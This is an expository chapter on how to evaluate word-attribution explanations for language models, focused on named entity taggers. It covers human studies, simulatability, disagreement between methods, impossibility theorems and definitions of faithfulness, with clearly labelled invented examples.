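*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses "utility" to mean whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal, such as making more accurate decisions.

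Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on another. For example, Map A is an invented heat map that highlights "abdicated", although its tagger has in effect memorised a list of names. Readers will probably like the map, and they may also correctly read that the verb has the highest score. But if they use it to predict what the tagger does with "Nicholas Romanov rusted in the rain in 1917", they will wrongly expect the person tag to disappear.

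Being able to predict a model's output doesn't guarantee good decisions either. A clinician may know that a tagger labels every capitalised word before "20 mg" as a drug and still have to work out whether a particular word is one. Decisions can also improve without the other three, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system that highlights random punctuation whenever the model is wrong.

### Recognising a text from its top words

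*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attribution methods on BERT classifiers, using 800 crowd workers. The texts were 100 film reviews, positive or negative, and 100 news items on four topics. Each worker saw only the highest-scoring words of a text, with a dot in place of every hidden word, and chose a label or "I don't know". Five workers judged each display. A text counted as recognised if the true label got more votes than any other answer.

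These are the percentages recognised among texts that BERT had classified correctly:

| Method | Reviews: 5 words | 20 words | 40 words | News: 5 words | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 87 | 87 | 79 | 87 | 80 |
| Gradient | 75 | 73 | 85 | 65 | 69 | 77 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 81 | 84 | 73 | 77 | 80 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 73 | 78 | 56 | 77 | 81 |
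| DeepLIFT | 52 | 60 | 67 | 61 | 69 | 77 |
| Gradient × input | 46 | 60 | 52 | 61 | 76 | 74 |
| LIME | 30 | 47 | 44 | 33 | 69 | 75 |
| Random words | 25 | 41 | 54 | 46 | 70 | 73 |

(Random words can score below 50% on a two-way choice because "I don't know" and tied votes count as failures.)

Integrated gradients had the best overall score on both datasets. The first four methods in the table did significantly better than random words on both, and the other three did not. On the news items, the lead of integrated gradients over random words fell from 33 points when workers saw five words to 7 when they saw forty, since any forty words from a news item are usually enough to identify its topic.

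Showing workers more words sometimes made a text's label harder to recognise. Lu and colleagues call this a flip, and it happened in 18 to 54 of the 100 film reviews, depending on the method. In one negative review, workers recognised the label from five or ten words but not from twenty, perhaps because the longer list included words like "well". Some flips may be due to chance, since no worker saw the same text twice and each display got only five votes.

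The workers' ranking differs from the automatic rankings mainly because of LIME. LIME came last with people on both datasets, below random words, but first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in deletion tests on film reviews from an earlier paper. The rank correlation between human recognition and comprehensiveness is 0.13 across the six methods and the random baseline that have scores on both, and 0.81 when LIME is excluded.

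This may not reflect a difference between people and metrics. The deletion scores come from a different experiment, and Lu and colleagues ran every method with its software's default settings. LIME is sensitive to the number of altered copies it makes, so it may have worked better in one set-up than in the other. However, LIME also did little better than random in ERASER's comparison with human-marked words, with an AUPRC of 0.280 against 0.259 for random.

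The workers had to find the true label, so a method that always picked the most positive words in a positive review would score well even if BERT had relied on something else. The other 400 workers repeated the task with texts that BERT had misclassified, where this problem is easier to see. Given five words from integrated gradients, they recognised the true topic of 50 of the 100 news items, compared with 15 for random words. But if BERT labels a business story as science, a faithful explanation of that output should contain words that suggest science. Lu and colleagues regard the result as strong, but scoring the workers' answers against BERT's label would have been a better test.

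An entity version of this task would have to hide the name, because most people can tell that "Nicholas Romanov" is a person without any context. Evaluators could show readers only the top context words, such as "abdicated" and "throne", beside a blank and ask for the entity's type. A wrong answer might only mean that the sentence doesn't make the type clear, since people in Agarwal and colleagues' masking study often guessed wrong even from the full context. A fair test would therefore compare accuracy from the top context words with accuracy from the full context, for the same entities.

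### How readers misjudge the colours

People can misread even a perfectly faithful saliency map. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 review sentences with a random colour intensity on every word, and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Since the colours were random, the ratings should have depended only on the rated word's colour.

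Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight characters, after which ratings fell. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings too, which suggests that readers mixed their own opinion of a word's importance with the importance shown. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually over the session.

A second experiment, using a fact-checking task with 25 German speakers, estimated how capital letters affected ratings. The statistical analysis places the ratings on a continuous scale, where one rating point corresponds to about 1.7 units on average. An initial capital added 0.41 units, about a quarter of a rating point. Writing the whole word in capitals added 1.91 units, just over one point, but with a standard error of 0.96. Capitals had no significant effect in the English experiment.

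Neighbouring words can distort the ratings too. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked the same kind of question about 150 English Wikipedia sentences. For example, if "New" in "New York" has a strong colour, does "York" look more important than its own colour implies? They tested 64 people with random scores and 36 with SHAP scores, and distinguished neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word from those that don't. The table gives F statistics, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, not its size in rating points.

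| Influence on the rating | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| The word's own colour | 580.9 (p < 0.0001) | 18.9 (p < 0.0001) |
| Word length | 16.4 (p < 0.0001) | 4.4 (p < 0.0001) |
| Left neighbour, same phrase | 0.51 (p = 0.038) | 0.00 (p = 0.49) |
| Right neighbour, same phrase | 0.00 (p = 0.58) | 1.09 (p = 0.01) |
| Left neighbour, not in a phrase | 1.50 (p = 0.002) | 0.00 (p = 0.37) |
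| Right neighbour, not in a phrase | 0.47 (p = 0.049) | 0.20 (p = 0.06) |

With random scores, a word's rating moved towards the colour of a left neighbour in the same phrase and away from the colour of neighbours outside the phrase. With SHAP scores, only right neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect, and its direction depended on how strongly coloured the rated word was. The word-length effect is well supported, since it appeared in every experiment in both papers. The evidence for the neighbour effects is weaker. Each experiment included four neighbour tests, so a cautious significance threshold would be 0.0125, and only one result in each column passes it.

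Several of these risks apply to names at once. If a map gives "Nicholas" and "in" the same score, the coloured box for "Nicholas" is still four times as wide. "Nicholas" also has a capital letter and is eight characters long, the length at which English ratings peaked. A reader who wants to know whether the tagger relied on the name or the context will therefore tend to overestimate the name's influence.

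The words in a name form the kind of phrase in which one word's colour can affect how people see the next. This matters for boundary errors. If a tagger marks only "Nicholas" as the person, the contrast between a dark "Nicholas" and a pale "Romanov" may be the most informative part of the map, and the reader may not notice it. Very pale colours also cause problems. One of Schuff and colleagues' participants, rating a word in a sentence about a man called David Bundren, commented that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

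When Schuff and colleagues replaced each word's coloured box with a bar, the word-length effect vanished. Adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted bias removed the drift over the session but introduced a new distortion by word length. Neither display fixed most of the other biases. An NER tool could draw one bar for the whole name and one for its context, which would avoid misreadings within the name. But that display would be useless for boundary errors, and the designer would still have to choose between summing and averaging the words' scores.

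### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how well a person or another model can predict a model's output with the help of its explanation. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, measured it with a model in place of people. They trained one agent, a model with the same architecture as the original, to reproduce the original's predictions from the text with its explanation. They trained a second agent on the text alone. The score is

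gain = F1 with explanations − F1 without explanations

where both F1 scores treat the original model's predictions as the right answers, even when those predictions were wrong.

They compared highlights of single words, of pairs of words and of pairs of phrases. The tasks involved two pieces of text, such as a claim and the evidence for it, and each pair joined a word or phrase from one text to a word or phrase from the other. These are the agents' F1 scores for explanations of BERT based on integrated gradients:

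| Task | No explanation | Single words | Word pairs | Phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 80.0 | 81.8 | 84.4 | 85.2 |

Phrase pairs did best in most of the comparisons across two models and three attribution methods. This is promising for NER, where a link between "Romanov" and "abdicated" might be easier to use than two separate highlights. But the gains depend on how the agent receives the explanation. For single words on SNLI, the gain is 1.3 points when symbols surround the highlighted words and 3.7 points when the words are added at the end of the text instead.

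Sun and colleagues compared the agents only with one that had no explanations. A third agent with random highlights would have shown how much of the gain came from highlighting any words at all.

The highlights may also give away the answer. For example, an explanation method could highlight the first word of the sentence whenever the tagger outputs PER and the last word whenever it outputs ORG. An agent would soon learn this code and predict the tagger's output perfectly, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what determined that output. The choice of which words to highlight can therefore leak the label, although Sun and colleagues argue that input highlights add no information that could do so.

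A model is an imperfect substitute for a person because it doesn't misjudge long words in a heat map and can learn from thousands of examples. Sun and colleagues justify the substitution by citing earlier work that found a positive correlation between automated simulatability and human judgements of usefulness. This correlation supports using agents to shortlist explanation methods, but not to estimate how much a clinician will benefit.

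Good entity taggers are usually right, which also makes it hard to tell whether an explanation helps people predict their outputs. If a tagger gets 94% of entities right, a person who ignores the explanation and always gives the correct type will predict 94% of its outputs. An evaluator should report results on the tagger's errors separately, or ask people to predict what will happen when the sentence changes. For example, a person could study the map for "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917" and then predict the tag after "rusted in the rain" replaces "abdicated the throne". They would see no map for the altered sentence, to avoid giving away the answer. This test would expose Map A.

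### Accepting and rejecting answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people check a model's answers to questions about short passages. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and could read both the passage and the explanation. The explanations always supported the displayed answer, even when it was wrong. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

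These are the percentages of correct judgements for the different kinds of highlighting:

| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| Conservative LRP (a version of LRP for transformers) | 72.5% |
| Words highlighted by people | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted in the passage | 71.7% |

The table does not establish that plausible highlights made people worse at spotting errors, because the differences between these conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The differences between the conditions with written explanations were not significant either (p = 0.33). With about 15 people and 120 judgements per condition, the study was too small to determine whether plausible highlights had this effect. Reliably detecting a fall from 79% to 72% would take about 590 independent judgements per condition.

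Pafla and colleagues base their warning about helpful explanations mainly on correlations. Participants who trusted the model more made fewer correct judgements (r = −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26). Integrated gradients had the lowest helpfulness ratings and the highest share of correct judgements. Convincing explanations may have led people to accept wrong answers, but half the answers were wrong, so trusting the model was bound to lead to many mistakes. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 50% of the time in this study, but 95% with a tagger that makes errors on 5% of its entities. With such a tagger, the correlations could easily disappear or reverse.

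The ratings were clearer, and participants found human highlights significantly more helpful than machine highlights, but no more helpful than highlighting the answer alone. They also rated explanations of right answers as more helpful than explanations of wrong ones, so collecting ratings only on correct predictions will make explanations look more helpful than they are overall. In named entity recognition, the equivalent of highlighting the answer is outlining the predicted name. Annotation tools already do this, so an attribution is worth showing only if it is more helpful than the outline.

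*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians. The model estimated a hospital patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours from data such as heart rate and laboratory results. Participants saw an attribution from integrated gradients, a counterfactual explanation (which changes in the data would lower the predicted risk) and a rule that was sufficient for the prediction. They rated their trust and understanding, and after each explanation they could revise their ranking of the five features that best indicated the patient's risk.

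Attributions had the most significant positive effects on trust, understanding and the rankings, and nearly half the participants preferred to see several types together. This is good evidence that clinicians value attributions. It doesn't show that attributions improve their decisions, because the model had correctly flagged all five patients as high-risk, so there was no wrong prediction to reject and more trust was always appropriate. The attributions also displayed more features than the counterfactuals (5.6 against 3.8 on average), which gave them more chances to change a ranking.

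A clinician can often check an extracted drug name by reading the sentence, without any explanation, but cannot look up whether a patient will deteriorate tomorrow. Brown and colleagues mention a related study by Hou and colleagues whose model read clinical notes, but that model also predicted deterioration rather than extracting entities. None of the experiments described here measured whether attributions help people accept or correct entities in clinical text, de-identification or annotation.

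### A study for entity recognition

A study could show participants sentences in which a tagger has outlined a name and given it a type. Participants would either accept the entity or correct it by changing its boundaries or type, or by removing it. The participants should be people who do this work, such as annotators or clinical coders.

Each participant checks 100 items, of which 20 are wrong. The errors should be the tagger's own, because an attribution for an invented error wouldn't explain anything the tagger did. They should include boundary errors, type errors, false alarms and missed entities. A missed entity has no outline, so the screen can show the phrase marked as "not a name", alongside some phrases that really aren't names. Two experts label all the items beforehand without seeing the tagger's output, and the researchers drop any item the experts can't agree on.

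The researchers assign each participant at random to one of three groups:

- **No explanation:** only the outline and the type.
- **Random highlights:** the real attribution scores, shuffled among the words.
- **Real attributions:** scores for the tagger's actual output, including when it is wrong.

Shuffling keeps the same set of scores but assigns them to different words. The scores should be shuffled separately within the name and within the context, so that the name keeps its share of the total. Articles and prepositions should keep their own scores, or participants may recognise the random maps by the strong scores on "the". Both highlighted groups should see bars rather than colours because of the word-length effect. Each participant should stay in one group, since someone who has seen nonsensical highlights may distrust the real ones afterwards.

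Participants in the two groups that see highlights get identical instructions, which state that the scores come from an explanation method and may be inaccurate. They learn which kind of highlights they saw only at the end. The group without highlights can't be blinded this way, which is one reason for including random highlights. The researchers who check the corrections should not know which group they came from, and the analyst should see only coded group names until the analysis is done.

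The main outcomes are:

- **Error detection:** the share of wrong items that participants reject. The share that they also correct properly should appear beside it.
- **Over-acceptance:** the share of wrong items that participants accept.
- **Needless changes:** the share of right items that participants change.
- **Time:** the median number of seconds per item.

Error detection and over-acceptance rates add up to 100%, so each can be calculated from the other. Studies also need to measure needless changes, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would look like a perfect checker.

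Here are some invented results:

| | No explanation | Random highlights | Real attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | 60% | 52% | 62% |
| Over-acceptance | 40% | 48% | 38% |
| Needless changes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Seconds per item | 7.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In this example, over-acceptance is ten points lower with the real attributions than with random highlights, but only slightly lower than with no explanation. The scores do contain useful information, but most of their benefit only offsets the harm of showing highlights at all. In a batch of 1,000 entities with 100 errors, a checker using the real attributions would catch two more errors than one given no explanation, and would take 25 minutes longer. That might be worthwhile for removing patient names, but probably not for indexing news.

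The study needs more participants than most of the studies above. Detecting a difference between 48% and 38% with 80% power takes about 380 independent judgements of wrong items per group, but judgements by the same person are not independent. If their correlation is 0.1 and each person judges 20 wrong items, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 1,100 judgements or 56 people per group. The analysis should also allow for some entities being harder than others, for instance with a logistic regression that includes random effects for participants and items.

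Krippendorff's alpha is a suitable agreement statistic because it works with many participants and with missing answers. Raw percentages would be misleading because most items are right, so participants who accept most of them will often agree by chance. Two people who each accept 90% of items at random will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they agree on 88%, the agreement beyond chance is only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The researchers should calculate alpha for each group and read it alongside error detection, since agreement also rises when an explanation leads everyone to accept the same wrong entity.

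The attribution method should first pass a planted-cue test on the same kind of tagger. Otherwise, if the real attributions do no better than the random ones, the researchers won't know whether the scores were wrong or people couldn't use them. People may also stay more alert when one item in five is wrong than when only one in twenty is, so the study should include a second round with 5% errors, which would be closer to ordinary work.

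## Why there is often no agreed answer to what a model used

The tests described so far assume that one set of attribution scores can be right and another wrong. That assumption is safe with a planted cue, because only one piece of evidence could have determined the label. But in an ordinary sentence, several different sets of scores can each describe the same tagger correctly.

### Redundant, combined and opposing evidence

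The first tagger in the deletion example gives "Nicholas Romanov" a PER probability of 0.98 when it sees the whole sentence, 0.95 with only the name, 0.90 with only the context and 0.10 with neither. There are at least three sensible ways to score the two pieces of evidence:

| Question | Name | Context |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the probability fall if this goes missing? (leave-one-out) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
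| How far does it rise if this is the only evidence? | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| What does this add on average over both orders? (Shapley) | 0.465 | 0.415 |

With only two pieces of evidence, the Shapley values are simply the averages of the first two rows.

All three rows are correct. Someone who wants to know whether a garbled verb would make the tagger miss this entity needs the first row, and someone who wants to know whether the tagger can recognise a person from context needs the second. The Shapley values divide the total rise of 0.88 among the words, but they don't predict the effect of any single deletion.

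The three rows all put the name first. They always agree on the order when there are only two pieces of evidence, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose a tagger's PER probability starts at 0.10, rises by 0.60 if the input contains at least one of "Nicholas" and "Romanov", and rises by 0.20 if it contains "abdicated". Leave-one-out gives 0 to each word of the name and 0.20 to the verb, while Shapley gives 0.30 to each word of the name and 0.20 to the verb. Leave-one-out therefore ranks the verb first and Shapley ranks it last, even though both calculations are exact.

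Even the amount of redundancy depends on the target score. The leave-one-out scores in the table cover 0.11 of the 0.88, or 12.5%. If the evaluator converts the same four probabilities to log-odds, the leave-one-out scores cover 43%.

The opposite problem arises when words matter only together. Suppose that a tagger gives "Red Cross" an ORG probability of 0.90 when both words are present and 0.05 otherwise, and that the surrounding context is never masked. Leave-one-out gives each word 0.85, which adds up to twice the actual rise. Shapley gives each word 0.425. Adding either word alone to a fully masked name changes nothing, so measuring it that way gives each word zero. A list with one number per word can't show that the effect depends on having both words.

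Evidence against a rival type causes a similar difficulty. Suppose that in "Ford was born in Omaha", adding "born" to the input leaves the raw PER score at 3.0 but lowers the raw ORG score from 3.0 to 0. If the target is the raw PER score, "born" gets no credit. If the target is the difference between the PER and ORG scores, it gets 3.0. If the target is the PER probability and there are no other labels, it gets 0.45, because the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95. A developer who saw only the first attribution map would conclude that the tagger had ignored "born", even though that word ruled out the car company.

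### How much the methods disagree

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attribution methods on two classifiers, a BiLSTM and the transformer DistilBERT. They explained 500 texts from each of five datasets and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. These are the averages for film-review sentences and for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs:

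| Methods compared | DistilBERT, reviews | DistilBERT, pairs | BiLSTM, reviews | BiLSTM, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

A τ of 0.05 means the methods order 52.5% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much higher on the BiLSTM with short reviews, so agreement depends on the model and the task as well as the methods. Attention did not correlate above 0.32 with any other method on either model.

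The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, since it counts the order of unimportant words as heavily as the order of important ones. If two maps of the Romanov sentence agree on the top three words but rank the other four in opposite orders, τ is only 0.43. Neely and colleagues show a review sentence in which nearly every method highlights "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

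Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement and applied them to tabular, text and image models. For an LSTM that sorts news texts by topic, they compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of those words at exactly the same rank, which is a very strict criterion. If one method ranks "Nicholas", "Romanov", "abdicated" and another ranks "throne", "Nicholas", "Romanov", they share two of their top three words but agree on no rank. Random rankings of a 44-word text would agree on about 2% of ranks. When rank within the top 11 was ignored, the plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words, against 25% expected by chance.

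Some of the disagreement is about which word of a phrase to highlight. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, ran six attribution methods on a DistilBERT model trained on sentence pairs. When the gradient method picked the noun in a determiner-noun phrase such as "the ships", gradient × input picked the determiner nearly half the time. About 10% of the tokens that integrated gradients and gradient × input ranked in their top four were punctuation, even though almost every sentence ends in a full stop.

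Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared whole phrases, counting a phrase as selected if a method picked any word in it. Their agreement score runs from 0.5 (no overlap) to 1 (identical selections), and it averaged 0.61 for words and 0.69 for phrases. When they compared each method's scores with a shuffled copy of the same scores, agreement averaged about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases, so the original averages beat this baseline by only about 0.03. Phrases seem to help more when the averages are compared with random baselines of 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases, but those baselines were calculated for four selected words, whereas the rule behind the 0.61 and 0.69 selects about seven for some methods.

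Comparing attribution maps phrase by phrase makes sense for the context around a name, where it hardly matters whether a map highlights "the" or "throne". It is less suitable within the name, because merging "Nicholas" and "Romanov" would hide the evidence about a boundary error.

### Whether faithful methods must agree

Neely and colleagues argue that nobody has justified the assumption that there is a single ideal ranking of the words a model used. People often rely on this assumption when they treat disagreement between attribution methods as proof that one has failed. They reason that the model used the words in one particular way and a faithful method reports that way, so two faithful methods must agree. Neely and colleagues trace this reasoning to Jain and Wallace, who argued in 2019 that attention is not an explanation, partly because it correlated weakly with other methods. They reply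 that the established methods don't correlate with one another either.

The tagger with two redundant name words shows that the assumption does not always hold. Leave-one-out and Shapley rank its words in opposite orders, although each correctly measures what it is defined to measure.

Disagreement is still evidence of a fault when two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP values, yet the τ between them on DistilBERT is at most 0.18 on all five datasets. If both used the same baseline, at least one must be a poor approximation.

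Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, propose a sequence of checks for when two methods disagree. An evaluator first confirms that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, then compares their baselines and how they represent an absent feature, and finally reruns each method with more computation to measure its approximation error. The disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after all these checks.

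They go too far in also stating, as a general principle, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Leave-one-out and Shapley hide different combinations of words, and the gap between their results reveals that the name and the context are redundant. On a tagger that simply added up its evidence, the two would agree. Comparing methods that differ in one known respect can therefore be a useful test of the model.

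Kamp and colleagues cautiously defend inferring faithfulness from agreement between methods. In science, a finding that researchers confirm by different means is more likely to be correct, so they argue that when most methods agree and one does not, the majority is more likely to be faithful. They add that some methods correlate by design.

Agreement between attribution methods is much weaker evidence of faithfulness when the methods are related. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP have an agreement of 0.97, but Grad-SHAP is built on integrated gradients, so this is not independent confirmation. LIME and a version of SHAP had the highest agreement in Kamp and colleagues' study, at 0.78 for words, but both work by hiding words, so an unnatural masked sentence could mislead them in the same way. A majority vote also depends on which methods are included, and adding three more variants of LIME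 would make LIME look more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree about a model when they train it. Agreement might then mean that the model is simpler and easier to explain, or only that the training rewarded agreement. Telling which is true requires a test that does not rely on agreement.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

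Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can be no better than guessing for certain questions about a model. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

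Completeness is usually seen as an advantage, but it makes each score depend on what the model does far from the input. Consider a model f with one numerical feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. A complete method must give the feature a score of f(1) − f(0). Suppose f is 0 at the baseline, rises to 1.2 at 0.7 and then falls to 0.9 at the input. The score is +0.9, which most readers would take to mean that a larger value raises the output, even though a larger value lowers it near the input.

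The proof generalises this trick. Choose any behaviour near the input and any score. A sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, contains a model with exactly that behaviour and that score, because one can bend the function between the input and the baseline without touching it near the input. So if a user must decide from the score alone between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, then

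specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correctly recognising each kind. A coin toss already achieves equality. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature.

The theorems assume features that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that similar proofs would work for discrete features with more than a few values. A word that is either visible or masked has only two. A simpler version of the problem remains, however, as three invented taggers for "Red Cross" show:

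| Tagger | Neither word | One word | Both words | Shapley value of each word | Fall if "Red" is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| Adds the words up | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.90 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Either word is enough | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.425 | 0 |

The three models have identical outputs on the original sentence and identical SHAP maps. Nobody could tell from the map whether hiding "Red" would remove the predicted entity or leave it unchanged.

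These are worst cases, and real training might avoid them. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images. None of the datasets was text, so it is an open question how often SHAP misleads people about real entity taggers.

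The theorem is about what users can infer from complete and linear methods. It does not cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. Some summaries describe the result too broadly. Sarpong and Commey, for example, say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of desirable properties at once, so disagreement is unavoidable.

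Nor does it stop anyone from finding out how a model behaves, because a user with a definite question can query the model directly. For one numerical feature, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that samples n values and reports any that change the output. It raises no false alarms, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ sets the range of values to search and L limits how steeply the output can change. With ε = 0.05 and L = δ = 1, 22 queries detect the effect 90% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and their example with ten pixels needs about 20,000 queries.

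Questions about a tagger often take less work to answer. To find out whether the tag on "Nicholas Romanov" depends on the verb, an evaluator can replace "abdicated" with 50 randomly chosen verbs and run the tagger on each version. If at least 10% of all verbs would change the tag, the chance that none of the 50 does is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A seven-word sentence has only 128 combinations of masked words, so an evaluator can run them all and look up the effect of masking any of the words rather than infer it from a summary.

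### Three definitions of faithfulness

Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, a faithful explanation matches the model's reasoning, but nobody has a separate account of a neural network's reasoning to compare it with. They find that existing tests of faithfulness assume that models making the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model making similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly on both, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. The third assumption fails for "Red Cross", because the two words name an organisation only when they appear together. The first fails on any ordinary test set where one tagger that memorises names and another that uses context produce the same entities.

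A defender of the definition can answer that it states an aim and that imperfect tests are normal in science. We also need the idea of faithfulness to criticise the tests. The complaint that a masked sentence is unnatural makes sense only if there is a fact about how the tagger handled the original sentence, which we might not learn from the masked one. A model's reasoning is also not always hidden, since researchers have traced part of GPT-2's reasoning by intervening on its components. Because faithfulness is a matter of degree, Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring it for particular tasks or regions of the input. A method might be faithful enough for sports scores but not for ordinary prose.

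A more recent definition is based on prediction rather than reasoning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls an attribution faithful with respect to a model, a named family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. The scores must predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within ξ (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for those interventions (validity), for instance by including masked words if the intervention is masking.

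Under the agreement condition, the dispute between leave-one-out and Shapley becomes a matter of arithmetic. Assume that the predicted effect of hiding both pieces of evidence is the sum of their scores:

| Intervention | Actual fall | Leave-one-out predicts | Shapley predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the name | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.465 |
| Hide the context | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.415 |
| Hide both | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

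Leave-one-out has no error if the family contains only single removals, and Shapley has none if it contains only the removal of both. No pair of scores fits all three rows, and the best compromise, about 0.34 for the name and 0.29 for the context, is off by 0.26 in every row. So for this tagger, no additive attribution is faithful to all three interventions with a tolerance below 0.26.

Critics could object that this makes faithfulness too easy to achieve. Leave-one-out predicts single removals perfectly because it consists of the measured results of those removals, and the developer of almost any method could similarly choose a family on which the method succeeds. But the validity condition is hard to meet, because fine-tuning for NER doesn't normally include masked words, and retraining a tagger with them produces a different tagger.

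A good remedy for the first problem is to test the scores on interventions that the method did not use, such as replacing the verb or hiding pairs of words. Naming the family of interventions also lets readers object to it, whereas they cannot check a bare claim of faithfulness. As for validity, an evaluator of an existing tagger can report agreement and state that the tagger never saw masks in training. Under the definition, the attribution would then be unproven, which seems fair.

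The remaining position is to judge an explanation by whether it suits a stated use. Bilodeau and colleagues urge users to define the end task concretely and then look for a method that does it well. Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the intended use.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose highlighted punctuation is useful but unfaithful, which shows that a useful explanation need not be faithful. This objection applies especially to Neely and colleagues' proposal, because matching human intuition is the same as plausibility.

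Whether an explanation must be faithful to the tagger depends on its use. To reliably predict how the tagger will respond to an altered sentence, users need an explanation that carries information about the tagger. But a clinician looking for evidence about a drug name can use a highlight even if it doesn't reflect what the tagger used. It is reasonable to judge explanations by how well they serve their use, as long as the evaluator says whether that use involves a claim about the model.

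### What an evaluation should report

Two evaluations of the same tagger can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. In this invented pair, the first might conclude that the tagger relies on names and the second that it relies on context:

| | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Target score | Probability that the whole span is a PER | Log ratio of PER to ORG |
| Unit | Words, averaged over the name and over the context | Phrases, summed over the name and over the context |
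| Baseline | Every word masked | Every word replaced by padding |
| Perturbation | Mask one word at a time | Substitute fluent words in random combinations |
| Question | Which word can the tagger least do without? | What separates a person from an organisation here? |

The choice of perturbation alone can reverse a ranking. In the running example, the tagger gives PER a probability of 0.90 when the evaluator masks the name. If the evaluator instead replaces the name with others that suit the context, nearly all of them will be people's names, and the probability might be 0.97. With the other three figures unchanged, the Shapley values become 0.43 for the name and 0.45 for the context, so the context now ranks first.

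Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, which they offer as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. The first five cover the model and the output it explains, the features and any grouping or rescaling before display, the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature, and the path or the combinations of features that the method samples. The other five are:

- the mathematical properties that the method has, such as completeness
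- the number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error
- the result of a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when random weights replace the trained ones
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- the known failures that could apply in this setting

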